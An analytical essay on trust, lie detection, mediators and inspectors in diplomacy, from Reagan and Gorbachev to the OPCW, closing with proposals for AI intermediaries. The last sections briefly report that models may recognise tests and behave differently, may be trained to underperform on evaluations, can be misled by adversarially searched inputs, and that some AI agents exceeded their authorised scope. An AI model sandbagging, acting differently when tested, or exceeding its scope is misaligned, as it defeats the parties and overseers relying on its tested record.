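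Of the three pairs of leaders Wheeler examines, only Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev bonded and reached a lasting agreement. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, bonded at their third meeting, a private lunch in September 1998. Pakistan's army chief, General Musharraf, then wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. In the third case, Barack Obama approached Iran's supreme leader but never met him.

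Janice Gross Stein objects that enemies can make peace without such a bond. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. Yet Sadat's visit to Israel in 1977 convinced most senior Israeli leaders that he wanted peace, and two years of hard bargaining produced a treaty that has lasted. Wheeler replies that Begin was not convinced, which is why President Carter had to mediate. Wheeler may be right about Begin, but the treaty still shows that a bond isn't necessary.

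A bond may not be enough either. Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, each said he trusted the other after their 2018 summit, but their next summit failed. Wheeler and Holmes suggest that one or both leaders might have been "fake bonding", pretending to warm to the other to get a better deal. If leaders can do this convincingly, a friendly meeting is poor evidence of good intentions.

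### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what people told them. Police officers, judges and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else when they judged the same statements.

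Some of the details suggest that negotiators may not need to see each other's faces. People who watched a speaker without sound were worse at spotting lies than those who could hear him, while people who only read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard everything. Talking to the speaker directly made people more inclined to believe him than onlookers were, but not significantly better at spotting lies.

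Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that his rival is honest or lying, and comes away from a meeting convinced that the rival was sincere. On these figures, an honest rival would make that impression 61% of the time and a liar 53%. The probability that the rival is honest is then

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.53) ≈ 54%

The meeting should hardly have changed the leader's mind. A skilled persuader, human or AI, might make the impression worth even less.

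Neville Chamberlain is the standard historical warning about personal rapport, as William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* points out. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he would keep his word. He later told his cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected, and that Hitler now respected him. Chamberlain misjudged Hitler's sincerity and believed in a personal tie that didn't exist. Hitler occupied Prague the following March.

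In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes separates Chamberlain's private intuitions about Hitler from his public declarations. This is sensible, since a leader who has just signed an agreement has to defend it in public. But Chamberlain's letter to his sister was private, and he relied on Hitler's promise despite the ruthlessness he noticed in him.

### Repeated dealings between professionals

The laboratory studies differ from diplomacy in important ways. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger, and the people judging it could not ask around or check it later. Negotiators may meet for months and have intelligence reports to compare with what they hear.

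Familiarity with a speaker helps people detect lies, but not by much. In experiments that tested this, people who had seen or heard the speaker before were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who hadn't. Bond and DePaulo add that even studies of long-term acquaintances have found accuracy within a few points of 50%.

A good liar will probably fool the same person in the same way each time, so repeated meetings add much less evidence than independent tests would. If ten meetings were independent tests and the rival seemed sincere in all of them, the leader in the example could raise his estimate to 80%. A kept promise may be more informative than a meeting. If honest negotiators keep 90% of their small promises and dishonest ones keep 60%, one kept promise raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 60%.

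Outside the laboratory, people usually say they discovered a lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Repeated dealings therefore probably help mainly by giving each side more statements to check. The studies do not test how well professionals use such checks, so they can't show that diplomats are wrong to value long acquaintance. They do suggest that a diplomat who claims to read people well is overconfident. Relying on kept promises is also risky, because a patient liar can tell the truth about small things until a lie is worth telling.

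### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

In 1962, two Soviet contacts misled Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and President Kennedy's brother, apparently without meaning to. Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer in Washington who had carried private messages between the Kennedys and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for more than a year, passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Robert Kennedy much the same in September. Moscow does not seem to have told either man about the nuclear missiles on their way to Cuba, so Kennedy could have judged their sincerity correctly and still believed something false.

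Kennedy nevertheless met Dobrynin again on the evening of 27 October, at the most dangerous point of the crisis. He said the United States would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles. He said it would also take its missiles out of Turkey within four or five months, but the president could not say so publicly.

Dobrynin reported to Moscow that he had never seen Robert Kennedy so upset, and that Kennedy had not picked arguments as he usually did. Only someone who knew Kennedy could have made that comparison. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles. However, historians who have used Soviet records think he had largely decided to give way before the report arrived, so the meeting may have affected the terms more than the decision.

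Rapport mattered more to the promise about Turkey. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev putting the promise in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back. The Soviets had to rely on his word, and the missiles left Turkey by April 1963. They probably relied less on Kennedy's character than on his being the president's brother, which made it unlikely that he was speaking only for himself. They could also check whether the missiles had gone. But even with rapport, the promise stayed secret, so Khrushchev could not cite it when accused of backing down for very little.

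### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky got on well but had no such authority. They led the American and Soviet delegations at talks in Geneva on medium-range nuclear missiles. The talks had stalled by the summer of 1982, and on 16 July the two men worked out a compromise during a walk in the mountains outside the city.

Each side would keep 75 missile launchers in Europe. A Soviet launcher carried one SS-20 missile with three warheads, making 225 warheads, while an American launcher carried four slow cruise missiles, making 300. The United States would give up its plan to deploy the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile that Soviet leaders particularly feared. The Soviets would also limit their SS-20s in Asia to 90.

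The two men agreed that either government could disown the package. Nitze had gone beyond his instructions, and officials in Washington objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviets kept fast missiles of their own. Moscow turned the package down too. The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the new American missiles began to arrive in Europe.

Because Nitze and Kvitsinsky trusted each other, they could explore concessions that neither government would have offered formally, without much fear that the other would exploit them. Their trust gave officials in Washington and Moscow no reason to like the package they worked out. The conversation was safe because it was deniable, but this also made the package easy to reject, since nobody in power had committed himself to it.

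### Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan recalled in his memoirs that he had long wanted to get a Soviet leader alone in a room and convince him that the United States had no designs on his country. He got his chance in Geneva in November 1985, when he and Gorbachev talked with only their interpreters present. They settled little about weapons but agreed to meet again.

At Reykjavik the following October they discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. By then each had a fairly good opinion of the other, but that did not change what either thought his country needed. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, and in December he and Reagan signed the treaty abolishing them.

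Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership that year that he had learned how much the "human factor" mattered in international politics. Wheeler thinks the bond between the two men let each interpret the other's peaceful signals correctly. The bond's effect is hard to separate from those of other causes. The Soviet economy was struggling, and Gorbachev had made major concessions, including accepting inspections on Soviet soil, that might have persuaded a less friendly president. Stein's view that several causes probably worked together seems safest.

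Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and inspectors went to Votkinsk and Utah under the treaty. Keating and Ruzicka treat hedging as a sign of doubtful trust, so by their test these precautions count against Wheeler. He could answer that leaders may trust each other while their governments keep taking precautions, as he argues about Trump and Kim. This is plausible, but it makes a bond very hard to detect, because almost the only evidence left is what the leaders themselves say.

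### Mediators who have to live with the result

An outside mediator such as George Mitchell can go home when the talks end. Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach's *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (1991) contrasts this kind of mediator with the "insider-partial", who comes from within the conflict. People trust insiders because they know them and expect to keep dealing with them. An insider who deceives one side may lose friends, standing or safety. Insiders also have to live under any bad agreement they help to make.

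One of their examples is Óscar Arias, the president of Costa Rica, whose plan became the basis of the regional peace agreement of 1987. He was not neutral. He openly criticised Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, but he also opposed the American-backed rebels fighting it, and the war was sending refugees into his country. The Sandinista government also accepted Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo, one of its best-known critics, as mediator with the rebels. By Kydd's reasoning, when a mediator told the rebels to compromise, they had more reason to believe him if he leaned their way. The government dropped Obando as mediator early in 1988, though he still witnessed the ceasefire that March.

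An insider's ties also expose him to threats from his own side and rarely help him in other conflicts. A Nicaraguan bishop whom both sides have known for 20 years would be a stranger in Sri Lanka. Outsiders have less to lose in any one conflict, so they depend more on reputation. Wehr and Lederach thought the two kinds of mediator could complement each other.

### Martti Ahtisaari's reputation

The Finnish diplomat Martti Ahtisaari worked as both mediator and inspector. He oversaw Namibia's transition to independence for the UN in 1989–90, and after becoming Finland's president he went to Belgrade with Chernomyrdin in 1999 to present the terms for ending the Kosovo war. In 2000 the Irish Republican Army let him and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa inspect some of its hidden weapons. They reported that the weapons were in secure storage and returned twice to check that nobody had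 used them.

None of this gave Ahtisaari personal ties in Aceh, an Indonesian province where rebels had fought for independence since 1976. A Finnish businessman, Juha Christensen, knew people on both sides and brought him in. Ahtisaari told the rebels at the start of 2005 that independence was not on offer, and by August the two sides had signed an agreement on self-government. His reputation helped bring both sides to Helsinki and probably made his bluntness easier to accept. But the rebels were already losing the war, and the tsunami of December 2004 had devastated the province.

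Later that year the UN asked him to settle the status of Kosovo. The Kosovo Albanians wanted independence, and Serbia would accept almost anything else. In 2007 he recommended independence under international supervision. Serbia rejected the plan, and Russia kept the Security Council from endorsing it. His work in 1999 had impressed Western governments, but it made many Serbs suspicious of him because they remembered him bringing NATO's terms. A mediator's reputation can therefore reach people who have never met him, but they may draw different conclusions from it. His reputation also could not produce a compromise between independence and Serbian rule that both sides would accept.

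### When the person leaves

Personal trust can disappear much faster than an institution's reputation. Reagan's years with Gorbachev did not settle for his successor, George H. W. Bush, whether to believe Gorbachev. After taking office in January 1989, Bush put negotiations with the Soviet Union on hold for several months while his officials reviewed policy. He formed a good opinion of Gorbachev at their Malta summit that December, but Wheeler observes, in Jervis and colleagues, that Bush was still weighing in 1990 whether to believe Gorbachev's assurances about the Baltic republics.

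The Oslo process lost people even faster. Holst, who had spoken to Arafat on Israel's behalf, died in January 1994, four months after the signing in Washington. An Israeli extremist murdered Rabin in November 1995, and the following year Israelis elected Netanyahu, who had opposed the agreement. Arafat still had a signed text and letters from the Israeli government, but he now had to deal with a prime minister who had taken no part in the talks.

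## Accountability: who appoints, pays, corrects and removes the intermediary

Governments that let an international organisation inspect or mediate usually have some say in who runs it. In 1960 Khrushchev demanded much more. The UN had sent troops to the newly independent Congo that July, and he accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of using them to help the West. According to the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), the official record of his speech to the General Assembly, he wanted to replace Hammarskjöld with three people, one each representing the Western, socialist and neutral countries.

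Khrushchev's argument applied to any Secretary-General, not just Hammarskjöld, because the three groups of countries each had their own idea of conscience. He admitted that the West would not trust a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and called this understandable. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union could not trust a Western one.

Khrushchev made his best-known remark on the subject the next year, when he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men" (quoted in Hammarskjöld, 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*). He told President Kennedy much the same in Vienna that June. According to Kennedy's account of the meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev added that arms inspection under such conditions was a form of espionage.

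Some delegates warned that three leaders would paralyse the UN. Suppose each of the three would approve 80% of proposed actions, independently of the others. If all three had to agree, they would approve only 51%. If two votes were enough, they would approve 90%. But the neutral member would then decide whenever East and West disagreed, so the Soviet Union would again depend on one man's neutrality.

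Soviet diplomats made the same demand in talks on banning nuclear tests, though they had earlier accepted a single administrator. Time's *The Three Horses* quotes their negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, as saying, "We are never again going to be caught with a neutral." A 1961 newspaper report, *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, describes their alternative, a council of one Eastern, one Western and one neutral member with supreme control over inspections. The treaty the two sides signed in 1963 allowed underground tests and had no inspectors.

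### Hammarskjöld's answer

Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961, in a speech that the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Dag Hammarskjöld’s 1961 Oxford lecture* calls his last major public one. He accepted that international officials have sympathies and ideals, and asked only that they recognise these and keep them from influencing their work, as a judge must. Two weeks later he told journalists that there was no neutral man, but there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man". Neutral action in this sense is close to impartiality.

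Some of Hammarskjöld's critics thought an international official should never take a position in a political dispute. He answered that UN members kept giving him jobs that made this impossible. The Security Council's basic instruction on the Congo was a single paragraph telling him to provide military help in consultation with the Congolese government. That government then split into rival camps, each with supporters among the UN's members, so any decision about whom to consult was bound to anger someone.

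He also described how the UN's founders tried to give governments some control over the Secretary-General without letting them direct him. The five permanent members of the Security Council must all accept a candidate. But the founders rejected a three-year term as too short for independence, and elected deputies because they would have answered to the bodies that elected them. They also refused to let governments approve the hiring of their own citizens.

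Staff on loan from governments worried him for a similar reason, since their future careers depended on those governments. He thought they could do valuable work but should not make up more than about a third of the staff. UNMOVIC later went further in Iraq and put all its inspectors on UN salaries.

Hammarskjöld's answer is weakest where these rules don't settle what to do. He consulted governments privately, set up advisory committees with members from opposing camps, and looked for guidance in the UN Charter and earlier decisions. He called the choices this left open "a question of conscience". Khrushchev had already said that he could not rely on the Secretary-General's conscience. A judge also works under more detailed law than the one paragraph Hammarskjöld had on the Congo, and the losing side can usually appeal.

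Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, on his way to negotiate in the Congo crisis. The Soviet Union then accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma. It could still veto any candidate for the job, and that may have been enough once Hammarskjöld, whom it had objected to, was gone.

The bodies below divide these powers in different ways. The company that builds an AI intermediary might hold several of them at once.

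| Intermediary | Who chooses it | Who reviews its work | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | The General Assembly, after a Security Council vote in which five states have a veto | The Assembly and the Council | The Charter has no procedure |
| Korean armistice inspectors | Two countries named by each side | Officers of the two sides | Either side, by expelling them |
| IAEA inspectors in a particular state | The IAEA, with that state's consent | The IAEA's management and Board | The inspected state, by withdrawing consent |
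| Head of the chemical weapons inspectorate | The member states | A council of 41 member states | The member states did so in 2002, unlawfully |

### Two neutrals for each side in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, an inspectorate much like the one Khrushchev later wanted, except that it had no neutral member between the two sides. The American-led UN Command chose Switzerland and Sweden as members, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral country as one whose troops had not fought in Korea, so two communist allies of North Korea qualified.

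The commission had to check that neither side brought in more troops or new weapons, apart from one-for-one replacements. Its teams watched ports and airfields on both sides. When the two pairs of members disagreed, nobody had a casting vote, and there was no independent authority above them. According to Jonsson, who studied the commission, its reports went to a joint military commission of the two sides, which passed them to the opposing commanders.

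*Arms Inspection In Korea*, a 1956 newspaper comment, says Sweden reported in 1954 that nobody had inspected anything in North Korea for many months. The next year Sweden recommended abolishing the commission. The comment adds that both Korean armies had built up their forces in the meantime. By May 1956 the commission had only three teams on each side, according to *Korean Truce Supervision*, a newspaper report.

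The UN Command also suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying. Time's *The Mess in Korea* pointed out that they hardly needed to spy, because they could learn a lot just by doing their job at South Korean docks and airfields. The communist side let inspectors see much less, so it learned more from the inspections than the UN Command did. South Korea had tried to drive these members out as early as November 1954, when, according to a United Nations record, its military police chief warned them to leave within a week.

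At the end of May 1956 the UN Command announced it was expelling the teams. The communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send inspectors to the south periodically. The UN Command refused on 4 June, according to *Expulsion in Korea*. A statement in Hansard (1956), the record of Britain's parliament, gives the reasons of the UN Command's governments, which included the communists' treatment of the commission and their refusal to reorganise it. All the commission's inspections ended that year, according to Dodis, a Swiss research centre that publishes diplomatic documents.

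Sweden's reports support the complaint about North Korea. But the United States also wanted to end inspections so that it could bring in weapons that the armistice banned. The State Department's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* covers both matters in a single chapter of documents. In 1957 the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban, and by early 1958 American nuclear weapons were in South Korea.

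The armistice has lasted 70 years without the inspections, although one UN delegate had called the commission its keystone and predicted that everything would collapse without it. Fear of another war probably did more to preserve the armistice than the inspectors did.

### Refusing individual inspectors

A state under IAEA safeguards can reject inspectors but can't choose them. Under the IAEA's template agreement, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector, and the state can still object at any time after consenting. The IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

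This right reassures a state that suspects a particular inspector of spying, but it also lets the state punish an inspector for an unwelcome report. In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, accusing them of falsely reporting that equipment was missing from a Tehran laboratory. The IAEA stood by the report and the inspectors, but they could not return to Iran.

On 16 September 2023 Grossi announced that Iran had withdrawn its consent for several more inspectors. They were among the IAEA's best experts on uranium enrichment, and he said their removal took away about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the agreement allowed this but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran's foreign ministry said Iran was within its rights, and blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany for using the Board for political ends.

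Iran's explanation suggests that it was retaliating against those governments, since it had no evident complaint about the inspectors' conduct. The removals could still weaken inspections. Suppose six experienced and six new inspectors share the visits equally, and an experienced inspector has a 60% chance of noticing a disguised change in a plant while a new one has a 20% chance. An average visit then has a 40% chance of catching it. If the state blocks no visits but removes four of the experienced inspectors, and new ones replace them, the chance falls to 27%.

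When a state rejects some inspectors, the inspectorate can refuse to work without them. When Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, Butler withdrew nearly all the others too. Iraq let the Americans back within about a week, after Russian mediation. The IAEA would find this harder to do in Iran, because withdrawing everyone would leave it knowing even less about the enrichment plants.

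In the IAEA's early years, member states also essentially nominated the inspectors, according to Findlay. Some staff suspected that if they found a violation, governments or their own managers would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it. An inspector who suspects this may not look very hard for violations, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty banning these weapons. In 2000 its member states unanimously re-elected its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded his resignation, accusing him of mismanaging finances, demoralising his staff and launching ill-considered initiatives.

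Bustani thought the real reason for his removal was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade it to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and made it harder to argue for an invasion. The timing fits his account but doesn't prove it, and the American complaints about his management may also have been sincere.

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and other members feared losing that money if Bustani stayed as its head. In April 2002, member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The tribunal that hears employment disputes for many international organisations ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, because letting member states end such appointments at will would expose officials to political pressure. Bustani received compensation, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

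The IAEA had come under similar pressure in 1982, after its annual conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States, its largest contributor, suspended its participation and withheld money until it had assurances that Israel remained a full member. The dispute was about membership, not an inspection, but the staff could see that the agency might lose American funding and participation if it offended the United States.

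### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria's government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

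Two OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had handled the evidence. Ian Henderson had assessed the two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This would suggest that rebels had staged the scene, as Russia and Syria claimed. The other inspector complained in June 2018 that a draft report misrepresented the findings. He thought, among other things, that the victims' reported symptoms did not fit chlorine. Both men's documents leaked in 2019.

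The OPCW replied that Henderson had not been part of the core investigating team, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. Outside experts had studied the cylinders and supported the official conclusion. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found in 2020 that both men had broken confidentiality rules. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

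That October Russia invited Bustani to address the UN Security Council in support of the dissenters, but Western members objected and the Council voted not to hear him. In his prepared statement, he urged Arias to let the inspectors present their evidence. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical staff who had denied the attack told the news agency AFP that officials had forced them to lie.

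The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW on what happened in Douma. The dissenters had a better case on procedure, because the OPCW was more visible in investigating how their views got out than in answering them. A published technical reply to Henderson in 2019 might have convinced some doubters. It would also have given Syria more material for attacking the report, and inspectors might argue less freely in private if they expected every disagreement to become public.

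### Control before and after a finding

Two rivals can avoid much of this trouble by sending their own inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensively they provided for verification. The three highest scores went to American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia, under which the parties inspected each other. The scores depend partly on the weights the authors chose, which gave depth of access more weight than the inspectors' independence.

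The powers that reassure a government about an inspector or mediator are often the ones it can use to change the findings. A state that can dismiss an inspector need not fear being stuck with a spy, but the inspector knows that a harsh report may end his work there. The danger is smaller when the state has to use its power before it knows what the inspector will find. A veto over who becomes Secretary-General therefore carries less of this risk than a right to remove him after an unpopular decision.

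Fixed terms follow this principle, though Bustani's dismissal showed that a term protects an official only if others enforce it. A head who can serve a second term also has a reason to please the governments that will vote on it. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which stops any one group from settling in permanently. But many staff will need another job afterwards, perhaps with their own governments, which was Hammarskjöld's worry about staff on loan.

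Published methods also commit both sides in advance, and the OPCW combines them with split samples. At least two laboratories, which must keep passing regular tests, analyse any sample that inspectors send away. If a state thinks each laboratory has a 10% chance of falsifying a result, the chance that two would do so independently is 1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that one government controls both, the total risk is about 6%, and adding more laboratories under the same control would not reduce it below 5%.

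The OPCW also mixes in control samples to check the laboratories' work. After the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that it had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample. Russia continued to dispute the case, but other governments could check the explanation against a procedure that existed before the attack.

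Review by a board that includes rivals makes it harder for one sponsor to suppress a finding, because another member usually has a reason to raise it. The IAEA's Board also avoids the deadlock of the Korean commission, since a majority can act even when Russia or the United States objects. Majority voting may be less reassuring to a government that keeps losing the votes. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, so it lost its vote in the body that reviews the inspectors' work.

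## Track record, limited mandate and confidentiality in an AI intermediary

Khrushchev's complaint that there were no neutral men applied to every human official. Some researchers now suggest giving part of the work to an AI intermediary, an AI system that inspects, carries messages or mediates between adversaries. Most of their proposals use language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can read ordinary documents and answer questions about them.

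### What researchers propose

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several such systems. In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns what that side wants. A neutral mediator system receives private information from both delegates and looks for a deal both sides would accept. In AI arbitration, the parties to a contract agree beforehand to send any dispute to an AI adjudicator, which collects evidence from both and explains its ruling. A party that disagrees can pay for human review.

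Confidential monitoring is the closest of these ideas to inspection. If A wants to show B that it is keeping an agreement but doesn't want to open its files, the two can jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both sides its answers and an assessment of whether it had proper access, and the operator deletes the data.

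Forethought lists its ideas roughly in order of how achievable they are with present technology, and puts confidential monitoring last. It concedes that nobody can yet provide the security needed for high-stakes negotiation or the verifiable neutrality needed for arbitration. It also accepts that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator system, as some participants did in the laboratory experiment with a computer mediator.

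*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes that parties give their documents to a language model in a closed environment. The model could return only the kinds of answer that the parties had approved in advance. This might be useful when the documents are long and untidy, which makes cryptographic methods impractical. Those methods already work for simpler problems, such as letting two millionaires find out who is richer without either revealing his wealth, because this only requires comparing two numbers.

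### What exists

The American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitrators for commercial disputes, has gone furthest in offering an AI intermediary to the public. In 2025 it announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, provided both parties opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the developers of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator trained it on more than 1,500 earlier awards. The system summarises the case, and the two sides check the summary. A human arbitrator considers their comments, has the system draft an award, and revises the draft if necessary. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the system's draft, and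 only the human can finalise the award.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) adds that the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues. Most disputes between hostile states would involve one or both.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediators against novice human ones and found the AI significantly better at reducing negative emotion. The AI also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that it helped people find better deals was only marginally significant. Novices are a fairly low standard, and people in an experiment have much less at stake than governments. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a more modest system, which prepares each side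 privately before the joint session, and compares it with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates.

In diplomacy, governments use AI mainly to advise their own side. Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that AI helps prepare negotiations and can adapt a draft agreement to better reflect Russia's position (Gândul, *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*). *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists scenario planning, consultations and ceasefire monitoring among the ways AI can support peace work. No AI system is widely known to have served as an intermediary between hostile states, though governments might well keep such a case secret.

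### What the record attaches to

The ICRC has kept its name and basic purpose since the nineteenth century, and the IAEA still works under its 1956 Statute, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. In a paper published in January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a mathematical puzzle, and it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Google has since released several newer versions of Flash, so this result is no guide to its current models, and a good result would not have been either.

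The parties could tie the track record to a frozen version of the system. Each would keep an identical copy of the model, its instructions and the software around it, along with a digital fingerprint of the kind inspectors computed for Iraqi hard drives. If the fingerprints still match after five years, the system is the one they tested. But it also has the same weaknesses, and each side has had five years to look for them. Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of a model can search efficiently for inputs that mislead it.

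Alternatively, the developer could update the model as long as every new version passed the same tests, much as the OPCW's laboratories must keep passing theirs. The track record would then be that of the test procedure, based on how well the versions that passed had performed afterwards. The parties would need years to find this out. A developer might also train a new version to do well on the tests without making it better at the job.

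An operator's record is easier to obtain. The American Arbitration Association has administered more than eight million cases since it was founded in 1926. This is good evidence that it can run a fair procedure, but it provides little evidence about its AI arbitrator's judgement, because human arbitrators decided those cases.

Adversaries are probably best served by a frozen version, because each side can check for itself that nothing has changed. If the parties replace it, they should probably discount the old version's record more than a government would discount the IAEA's after a change of leadership. A new Director General takes over the same rules and most of the same staff, while a new model may differ from the old one in ways even its developer doesn't know about.

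### What 300 clean trials show

A frozen system can build up a record much faster than a human body, because the parties can give it hundreds of test cases in a day. Statisticians interpret a record without failures by using the "rule of three". If a system fails each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean trials, the parties can therefore say with 95% confidence that

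failure rate ≤ 3/n

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with no failures.

A 1% failure rate would still be worrying in a busy system, because a system that decided 50 disputes would have a 39% chance of getting at least one wrong. But human intermediaries rarely have a record that rules out much higher rates. A mediator who has handled four disputes without a known failure could still have a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

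The trials have to be independent. If the testers write ten versions of each of 30 disputes, and the system's success depends on the dispute and not on the wording, they have 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the limit is about 10%.

A hostile government could accept the arithmetic and still doubt the record, because the case that matters may be unlike the trials. Suppose a system never fails on genuine documents but fails 20% of the time when one side submits forgeries. If only three of the 300 trials include forgeries, there is a 51% chance that the system passes all of them. The parties would then conclude that it fails at most 1% of the time, even though it would fail 20% of the time in a crisis where one side forges documents.

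Advanced models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may behave differently in one. A related problem is that a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider this problem very difficult and unsolved. Testers can make a trial harder to recognise by using real files and mixing it with ordinary work, as the OPCW does with its control samples, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

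### Rerunning past disputes

A frozen system has an advantage over any human because both sides can run identical copies of it on past disputes, as often as they like, to see what it would have decided. The United States and Russia could each give it the file on the Krasnoyarsk radar as it stood in 1984 and check whether it accepted the Soviet explanation.

Famous disputes are poor tests of an AI intermediary, because it has probably learned from its training data how they ended. Disputes that never became public are better, and a government can test its own copy of the model on disputes from its secret files without showing the files to anyone.

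A commercial parallel already exists. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator. One party can submit its side of a dispute and get a non-binding decision before starting a formal case.

The same ability lets a party test its arguments before the real dispute. If a weak argument persuades the system in only 10% of wordings, a government that tries 20 drafts, which no human mediator would allow, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. It can then submit that draft, though the other side's evidence may still defeat it.

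### Written limits and enforced limits

The host state can keep IAEA inspectors within their mandate by sending officials with them and locking the doors to other areas. An AI intermediary's mandate might be a page of instructions about which files to read and which questions to answer, which would influence what the model does but not guarantee it. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company exceeded their authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved a planned model partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported that September.

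Engineers can enforce some limits outside the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a system in which two AI agents negotiate through a separate program that checks every message. Each agent has instructions to keep its private valuations secret, except in one permitted type of message. If an agent reveals a bid before bidding closes, or makes an offer that refers to a past deadline, the program rejects the message and returns it. The program also logs every message and the result of each check.

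A program like this is better suited to rules about form and timing than to rules about meaning. For example, an agent could add to a valid offer that its government hopes to finish by Friday. The remark might reveal that the government is desperate for a deal, but it would break no rule about the form of an offer.

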